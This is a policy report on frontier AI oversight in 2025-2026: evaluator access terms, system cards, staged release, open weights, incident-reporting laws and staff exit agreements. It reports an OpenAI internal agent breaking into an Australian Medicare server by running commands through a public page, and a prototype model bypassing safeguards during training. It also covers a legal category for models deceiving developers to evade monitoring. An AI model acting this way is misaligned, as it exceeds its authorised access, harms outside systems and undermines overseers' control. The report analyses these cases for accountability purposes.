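President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, specified for the first time how many days of access the government could have. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates according to their cyber capabilities. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other "trusted partners". The period ends when those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offers five days is within the framework. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

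The number was negotiated. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Neither the order nor the reported negotiations tied the number to how long a particular test takes. The assessments may build on CAISI's existing work, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes as focused on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.

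### Access and the right to publish

Before 2026, private evaluators usually got deeper access case by case. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. The evidence for METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report, along with answers to more than two dozen questions.

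In exchange for such access, companies usually reviewed what the evaluators wrote. After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, co-author Sato listed what METR had redacted, including details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. He considered the review reasonable for a publication that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

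Interest in stronger terms grew after the Hugging Face incident. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all frontier developers to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that Amodei committed Anthropic to this and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly made the same commitment. Later that month six companies promised independent auditing or evaluation in the White House Accord, which did not specify how the auditing or evaluation should work.

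Evaluators and other researchers published their own terms on 18 September. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for as much access as a company's own senior risk assessors have, including private conversations with staff. Under its terms, evaluators should control their reports, subject only to time-limited redactions that protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. They should have no other significant business with the company and should be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits. The letter does not specify how long evaluations should last or ask for the power to stop a release.

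Publication was the hardest term to agree on. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", but two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said that account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic's position had apparently softened, and a week later it announced terms for METR that ruled out a veto.

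Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators have three tiers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR was the only evaluator in it in October 2026. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that was reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, was in the first tier.

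On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, published unusually detailed terms. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Amodei's pledge was for "ongoing" access | Four months |
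| Systems | Internal tools on a par with Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| Contact with staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague, except in excluded categories | Free discussion with pre-approved employees only |
| Excluded material | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal Slack messages |
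| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Reply to redactions | METR may say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

The biggest difference is in how evaluators can use what employees tell them. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish information from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to attest. Apollo could therefore make only limited use in its public report of an employee's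 account of a problem that left no written trace.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. The terms support the critics on one narrow point, that this isn't employee-like access, since ordinary employees don't need permission to talk to most of their colleagues.

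Anthropic's programme also departs from the evaluators' letter. Its first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. The letter's conditions would rule out an evaluator with that much other business with the company.

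### Stopping a launch, and the new audit laws

Embedded evaluators can warn a company and, within limits, the public, but the published terms give them no veto over a release. Many company frameworks contain conditions for halting a launch, although the company decides whether a test result meets them. The EU comes closer to an outside veto, because the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An outside evaluation could give the Commission grounds to do so, but the evaluator cannot order these measures itself.

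Illinois's annual audits, which begin in 2028, will make it harder for a developer to promise outside testing in its framework and then skip it. But auditors only check compliance, so they don't have to call a model unsafe when the framework is weak. A yearly audit may also come long after a model launches.

Two California bills addressed who the auditors would be. The version of SB 813 that legislators debated in 2025 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers' safety measures, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. A reasonable worry about such a scheme is that certifiers would compete for customers by being lenient. AB 1405, from the same year, would have set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill focused on how long a test should last or what a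 tester may see.

The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, combines several of these ideas. The Department of Commerce would oversee independent organisations that audit developers, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). The draft would also override state laws regulating AI models for three years, which could displace Illinois's audits before or soon after they begin. It would formally authorise CAISI, which Congress has not yet done, and give it up to $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

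The American AI Security Act is the only one of these American proposals that would make a launch depend on an outside test. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would settle several of the open terms at once:

- **Length:** 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 days.
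- **Version:** the model before its first release, and again after any substantial modification.
- **Access:** the model itself, plus information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans, all for the NSA.
- **Effect:** the developer can generally deploy the model only if it implements the NSA's recommendations.

If the government misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by default. The bill was before House committees in November 2026. Gottheimer argues that private testers cannot replace such reviews because they lack capacity and security clearances.

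### Fixed or negotiated terms

The case for fixed terms starts with evaluators' dependence on Anthropic and OpenAI, which choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting their findings on the Hugging Face incident. They stood by those findings and said that they had omitted nothing else important to their conclusions. If the law guaranteed access, evaluators would have less reason to weigh the risk of losing future invitations.

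Fixed terms would also make results comparable. A report that finds no problems after two months with the final model and its training records is stronger evidence than one that finds none after three days with an early checkpoint, but a developer can describe both as independent testing in a press release. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison supports fixed terms more than it supports Anthropic's own scheme, since bank examiners work for a public authority and banks do not choose them.

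Supporters of negotiation reply that the right terms depend on what is being investigated. A search for a known software flaw may take days, while an investigation of whether training encouraged a model to deceive its developers needs months and different records. A legal minimum can become the standard offer, even when the work needs longer. Trade secrets are also a difficulty, because evaluators may need the same training details that a rival would want. Negotiation can also move quickly. Anthropic changed its position on publication within about ten days, much faster than a legislature could have acted, though press coverage and the evaluators' public letter may have helped.

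These arguments are strongest for the length of a test and the depth of access. They are much weaker for the right to publish, because an evaluator's freedom to report an unfavourable finding need not vary with the kind of test, and narrow redactions can protect trade secrets. They are weakest for disclosure of the terms. A rule that every outside evaluation must state its length, the version tested, the access given and any redactions would leave companies and evaluators free to negotiate all four, and would help readers judge how much weight to give a clean result.

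## Release practices: system cards, staged release and restricted access

When OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019, it combined three practices that later became separate norms. It published a model card, a short document describing the model. It released four sizes of the model over nine months, starting with the smallest. It also let outside research organisations study larger versions before the public could use them. California law now requires developers to publish a similar document when they launch their most capable models. Neither California nor the EU requires staged release as such, and both leave most decisions about restricting access to the developer.

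### From model cards to system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed a standard form for describing a trained model, so that potential users and regulators could compare models. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the form had nine sections, including training data, performance measures and ethical considerations. Developers were to report results by demographic and cultural group. The paper's two sample cards described a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments. Each card was meant to be a page or two long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021).

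By July 2023 the expected contents of a system card had changed. In the White House commitments that month, companies agreed to report their safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities where publishing the results was responsible. They also agreed to report major limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial tests. Google and other companies made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at the Seoul summit in May 2024. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes from these texts, and the quoted passages set no deadline. Publishing the card on launch day was therefore a custom that went beyond the written promises.

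### Late and missing cards in 2025

Google departed from the custom in late March 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card while claiming that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. In it, Google promised one detailed technical report per model family, with the next due after the 2.5 series became generally available. Under that timetable, Google could offer a preview model to the public before publishing a full report on it.

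Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". A longer report seems to have appeared in late June, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, which asked Google to:

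- define deployment as the point when the public can use a model
- publish safety evaluations on a set timetable for every future release
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model, with exact testing dates.

Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. In April, it had not answered Fortune's question about government testing. Google's defence fits the wording of the pledges, which set no date. The critics had a stronger case on their purpose, because people had used the model for about three weeks with little information about its risks.

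OpenAI had published its system card for Deep Research, a research tool, weeks after launch. When it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it said it would not publish a card because the model was "not a frontier model", arguing that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. The White House pledge gave this argument some support, since it covered only models more powerful than any already released. But the custom of publishing cards was broader than the pledge, and TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) treated the missing card as a departure from OpenAI's usual practice.

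Results that became public later show why readers might want a system card even for a model behind the frontier. GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on human-written jailbreak prompts but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT*. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did better on StrongReject.

Meta did publish a card for Llama 4, but researchers criticised it as short and lacking detail. This criticism, like the reaction to Google and OpenAI, is good evidence that people expected a prompt and informative card. It is weaker evidence of what developers expected of one another, because the critics Fortune named were lawmakers, academics and policy experts rather than rival companies.

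### What developers must now publish or file

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a "transparency report" before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their frameworks. A system card with this information counts as the report.

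A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice must send a "Model Report" to the regulator, the AI Office. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes the report's contents in detail.

| | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The public | The AI Office |
| Deadline | Before or at deployment | By the time the model goes on the market, with a possible delay of up to 15 business days |
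| Evidence on risk | Summaries of assessments and results | A detailed justification for accepting the risks, all relevant test results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, and whatever other laws require | Only what national security law requires |
| Updates | A new report for each substantially modified version | When events undermine the case for accepting the risks, and at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |

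A signatory can use the 15-day delay only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must also promptly file an interim report giving its reasons for going ahead. The public may see very little of these reports, because the Code's narrow condition for publishing a summary of a framework applies to them too. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories owe a summary only when a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market. CSET criticises this as a serious limit on public scrutiny.

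SB 53 would have prevented some of the disputes of 2025. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A public preview would therefore normally count. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the law's threshold for computing power, Google would have needed a report on the first day of the preview. OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 would also have failed if that model had crossed the threshold, because the requirement depends on the computing power used in training, not on whether a newer model does better.

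A system card with little detail could still comply with SB 53, which sets no minimum length and encourages developers to match or exceed best practice in their reports but does not require it. Its list of required disclosures is also narrower than the White House pledge. It leaves out fairness, bias and any adversarial tests unrelated to catastrophic risk, so a developer could stop publishing those findings without breaching the statute. The laws in New York and Illinois contain similar reporting duties, and Illinois's yearly audits will also cover the reports, as METR explains.

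### GPT-2 and the first staged release

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's own account of the GPT-2 release. The company released a version with 124 million parameters (weights) in February 2019, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. It released the full version, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

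OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions of GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. Larger versions generally wrote more coherent text, so OpenAI could release a smaller one and study how people used it before deciding whether to release the next. It also wanted to give researchers time to work on countermeasures and the public time to become more sceptical of what they read.

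Between releases of GPT-2, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found some discussion, which had declined by mid-May, but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. The people discussing misuse seemed to have little technical skill, and OpenAI thought media coverage of the model had prompted their interest. It warned that this monitoring could easily miss governments and sophisticated criminals.

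Four organisations, including Cornell University and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, studied the model under agreements with OpenAI. According to a summary of the standard terms, partners had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it for publication. They also needed the company's written approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds.

OpenAI concluded that it had seen enough beneficial use of GPT-2, and little enough planned misuse, to release the full model. The evidence cannot show that staged release prevented harm, since GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. The effect of staging also depended on whether others published similar models. Two students at Brown University did, partly to show that it was feasible, while a student in Munich decided against publishing his after talking to researchers. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that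 motivated people could replicate the model whatever OpenAI withheld. They recommended that AI developers discuss release plans with one another and agree on principles for weighing benefits against risks.

### Turning staged release into guidance

Other developers were already similarly cautious. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their text generator GROVER in stages, and Hugging Face held back some of its language models. OpenAI also worked on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups.

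The most detailed result came four years later, in the Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023). It contains 22 guidelines, and which ones apply depends on how capable the model is and how the developer plans to release it. For frontier models, it recommends staged release and restricted access at first, "until adequate safeguards are demonstrated". It does not specify how long each stage should last or who decides whether the safeguards are adequate. Microsoft, OpenAI and other organisations worked on the guidance, but it remained voluntary.

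There were practical reasons to leave the timing open. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found no standard time frame for staged release and said that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A developer may also lose control of the timetable. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, which leaked 12 days later.

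The EU Code later included staged access in its list of possible safety measures. A signatory might limit a model to vetted users, widen access as it monitors how people use the model, or hold back the weights at first. These are only examples, so a developer that releases a model to everyone at once does not break the Code if it can justify the remaining risk in another way. SB 53 does not mention staging, so a developer that stages its releases in California does so by choice, unless it has promised to in its own framework.

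### Restricted access to cyber abilities

In a staged release, the developer expects to widen access over time, but a developer may instead limit some abilities to selected users indefinitely. The leading American developers did this with cyber abilities in 2026, because a model that finds software flaws can help people attack systems as well as repair them.

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to chosen users, while OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra more widely but restrict its cyber abilities. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named Astra as its first model at the "critical" cyber level of its Preparedness Framework. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, with ordinary paying customers to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI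 also planned to widen access and relax the safeguards for some users through a programme called Daybreak.

No American law directly required these restrictions. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 assumes that developers will give some models to "trusted partners" first, but compliance is voluntary and the choice of other partners is left largely to the developer. California's SB 53 requires developers to report generally applicable restrictions on a model's use, but not to impose any. A restriction becomes binding under the California law if the developer promises it in its published framework.

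The EU Code goes further and allows signatories to put a model on the market only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take appropriate measures, which include withholding the model or restricting its availability as necessary. The duty to restrict access follows from the developer's own assessment. For example, a developer that concludes a model's cyber risk is acceptable only if use is limited to vetted security teams could not offer that version to everyone.

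Choosing users was already a problem with GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues found that each agreement had to be negotiated in detail, and they suggested vetting partners once for several models. They also warned that every extra partner made a leak more likely, and that private sharing could disadvantage researchers with few resources or create commercial conflicts of interest. For models with cyber abilities, restricting access to a short list of users protects against misuse but may exclude the small teams that maintain widely used software.

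*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not depend on the developer's goodwill. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code creates such a board.

### The dispute over open weights

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Meta did so with Llama 4, and OpenAI eventually did so with every size of GPT-2. Developers have no shared norm on whether releasing the most capable models this way is responsible.

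Supporters of open release argue that it spreads the benefits of AI. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* gives the example that speakers of languages with too little text to train a model from scratch may be able to adapt an open multilingual model. Open weights also let researchers examine a model without the developer's permission. And if others can soon build something similar, withholding the weights may do little more than delay access to the model's capabilities.

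Opponents of releasing model weights point out that a developer cannot recall them once people have downloaded them, and that users can remove safeguards by training the model further. If Anthropic or OpenAI finds that a customer is misusing a hosted model, it can close the account or strengthen the safeguards. The objection is stronger when the model is more dangerous, and weaker when an equally capable one is already public. OpenAI judged after nine months that the risk of releasing GPT-2 was low enough, but that is little evidence that it would be safe to release a model that can break into computer systems.

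Common wording has been easy to find only for very general principles. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* stated that all developers must put safety first, however open their releases. The organisation's later guidance for open frontier models more specifically advised developers to "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access". The blogger Tim Boucher read this as a polite way of telling them not to publish the weights. A supporter of open release could accept the general statement but reject the specific advice.

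The two sides also need different things from a rule. Gradual access, user vetting and withdrawal work only if the developer still controls the model, so a law that required them would effectively ban open weights. A law that exempted open models would not cover the releases that opponents worry about most. Even neutral wording can affect the two groups differently. The EU Code calls for signatories to have safeguards that withstand attacks, including further training by a hostile user, and takes into account how the model is released. A company that hosts its model can block such training, but one that publishes the weights needs safeguards that survive it.

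Lawmakers also differ on whether a rival's open model should change a developer's duties. The EU Code exempts a model from its security measures if a more capable model's weights are already public, presumably because stealing the weaker one would gain a thief little. The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 leaves out information that is publicly available in similar form, but only from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot dismiss a risk because a competitor's open model already gives the same dangerous answers. SB 53 otherwise treats open and hosted releases alike, since publishing the weights counts as deployment and requires the same report.

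### What outsiders can check

Anyone can see whether a developer published a report on launch day and whether it covers the required topics. This makes a reporting requirement well suited to a statute, even though outsiders will struggle to verify the results. The dates of a staged release are just as visible, but no one can tell from them whether a stage was long enough. For GPT-2, the right length depended on what OpenAI learned between releases, so a fixed minimum would have been too long for some models and too short for others.

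Decisions about whom to give restricted access are much harder to check. A developer has to judge whether applicants are who they claim to be, whether they need the capability for defence and whether they can keep their access secure. An attacker posing as a hospital's security team might submit the same application as a real team would. Outsiders seldom see the applications, and publishing them could help attackers write better ones.

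A law could leave the choice of users to developers and still require them to publish their criteria, report how many applicants they admit and give reasons for refusals. SB 53's requirement to disclose "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" might already cover the criteria, but it does not clearly cover decisions about individual applicants.

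## Reporting incidents, sharing findings and protecting staff who speak up

A system card covers what a developer knew about a model at launch. Other problems emerge later, when someone misuses the model, a rival's researchers find a flaw in it, or an employee decides the company is taking too much risk. California now requires developers to report the most serious incidents to the state and protects some employees who raise concerns. Developers still largely decide for themselves what to tell one another.

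### What developers disclosed by choice

Developers published reports of misuse before any AI law required it. Since 2024 OpenAI has regularly described how it closed accounts used for influence campaigns and cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations. It had detected the campaign two months earlier, in mid-September.

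Developers could also choose not to disclose incidents publicly. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but did not tell the public or the FBI because its executives believed the hacker had taken no customer data and was a private individual.

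A report about a customer's misuse embarrasses the developer a little, but it also shows that the company's monitoring worked. A break-in, or a model that acts against its instructions, shows that the company's own controls failed. Developers therefore have the least reason to volunteer reports of these failures, which are also the hardest for outsiders to discover.

### What the law now requires

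California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute's text, as archived by AGORA, recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it, materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
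- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last kind can occur before any harm is done. The California Legislature records that amendments narrowed the bill by limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

The RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies this definition but shortens the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't delay its report by prolonging its investigation.

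The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets incident reporting deadlines according to the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

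| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in August 2026 | Yes | No, starts on 1 January 2027 | Yes, for signatories |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days from learning of the model's involvement |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
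| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| First report | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | Same | Dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the company's response and any recommendations to the authorities |
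| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |

The EU requires the final report on an incident to include a root cause analysis. The Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but the law firm says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

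All of these deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly may discover an incident months late and still report it on time. The EU Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look for incidents, for example in media and police reports, and to make it easier for users and others to report them.

The public will learn little from the American reports. California and New York exempt them from public records requests and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information once a year. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists California's first summary as due on 1 January 2027. New York's is due a year later. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also finds it unclear what consequences reports to the California office will have.

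### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it got the Medicare server to run commands sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

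OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, 29 days later, the company emailed a public inbox for cybersecurity tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. OpenAI had contacts at a much higher level. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Sam Altman in California in early September.

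The government was slow too. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach. A reporting deadline would not have prevented that part of the delay, which happened because the urgent warning went to a mailbox that staff checked once a day.

Based on the public facts, none of the three texts required OpenAI to tell Australia, and only the EU Code might have required it to tell anyone. California's law was in force, but the breach killed or injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The only reporting category that could have applied was deception of the developer. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes a prototype model that bypassed safeguards during training, which could count as getting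 around controls. The statute also requires deception aimed at OpenAI and a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the published accounts establish neither. If the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had until 27 August, counting from 12 August, to report it to an office in California.

New York's law had not taken effect, and it probably would not have covered the breach either, because it uses the same definition. If it had applied, the deadline would have been 15 August.

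The EU Code is the closest fit, since its five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. OpenAI is a signatory and had documented the incident no later than ten days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. If the Code applied, a report was due by 17 August. But it is unclear whether reading files on an Australian statistics server counts as "serious", and Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting open. The agent was also internal, and the AI Act's duties are aimed at models that companies put on the European market, although the Code refers to incidents along the "entire model lifecycle". Any report would have gone to the AI Office, and the Code would not have required OpenAI to inform Services Australia.

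TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that Australian law already required firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, but had no matching rule for an AI company whose product carried out the intrusion. CNA reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October that they could choose whether to notify, and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so.

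Prime Minister Anthony Albanese nevertheless said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His reaction is good evidence that governments expect prompt warning whether or not a statute requires it. The companies' answers suggest that developers accept this expectation in principle, though the companies answered under pressure, after the breach had become a scandal.

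Australia plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would codify the norm of reporting incidents. In November Albanese accepted a review's recommendation that AI companies be required to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning AI behaviour that developers did not intend. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that companies would have to inform affected parties within a set period, still undecided, and that companies that report promptly could expect some protection from penalties. The duty to inform affected parties would fill the largest gap that the Medicare case exposed in the American and European rules.

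### Exchange between developers

Developers have their own reasons to warn one another. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and an attacker OpenAI has banned can open an account with Anthropic. The White House commitments of 2023 included a promise to share such information but did not specify what a company had to share or how quickly.

The Frontier Model Forum supplied some of the missing detail in March 2025, when it announced that all its members, then OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, had signed an information-sharing agreement. It covers ways to defeat a model's safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and abilities dangerous enough to threaten the public. Outsiders know the agreement mainly from the Forum's own descriptions, which don't show whether a member ever has to share a particular finding.

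Competition law is one reason for a narrow, formal agreement. Rivals that discuss their plans in private can be accused of coordinating them. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because the information is technical and very different from prices or business plans. A warning about a new jailbreak fits that description well, but news that an unreleased model can design a pathogen fits less well because competitors also learn from it how advanced the model is and perhaps when it will launch.

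AI companies limit what they share with each other even where the law allows it, because a full description of an attack can teach others to repeat it and because they compete for the same customers and staff. Sharing therefore depends largely on whether a researcher who finds a problem knows and trusts someone at the other company. Such contacts can work faster than a formal channel, but they disappear when people change jobs, and they favour companies whose staff already know one another.

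OpenAI and Anthropic, which are direct competitors, tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. Each gave the other API access to its models with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings, including unflattering ones, on 27 August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes.

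The tests were a pilot, and the published reports give no timetable for another round. They were also in tension with the companies' ordinary contracts. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products, and Wired reported at the start of August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access for breaking them. Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which it called standard practice in the industry, and OpenAI also described evaluating rivals' systems as an industry standard. Both companies appealed to the same unwritten norm during a commercial dispute, which is better evidence for it than either company's blog post about cooperation. Under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code's incident rules, reports go to public authorities, so a developer that refused a rival's safety testers would breach none of them.

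### OpenAI's exit agreements

For years, OpenAI expected staff who left to keep their criticisms to themselves. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage it. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned. The agreement also forbade those who signed to mention that it existed.

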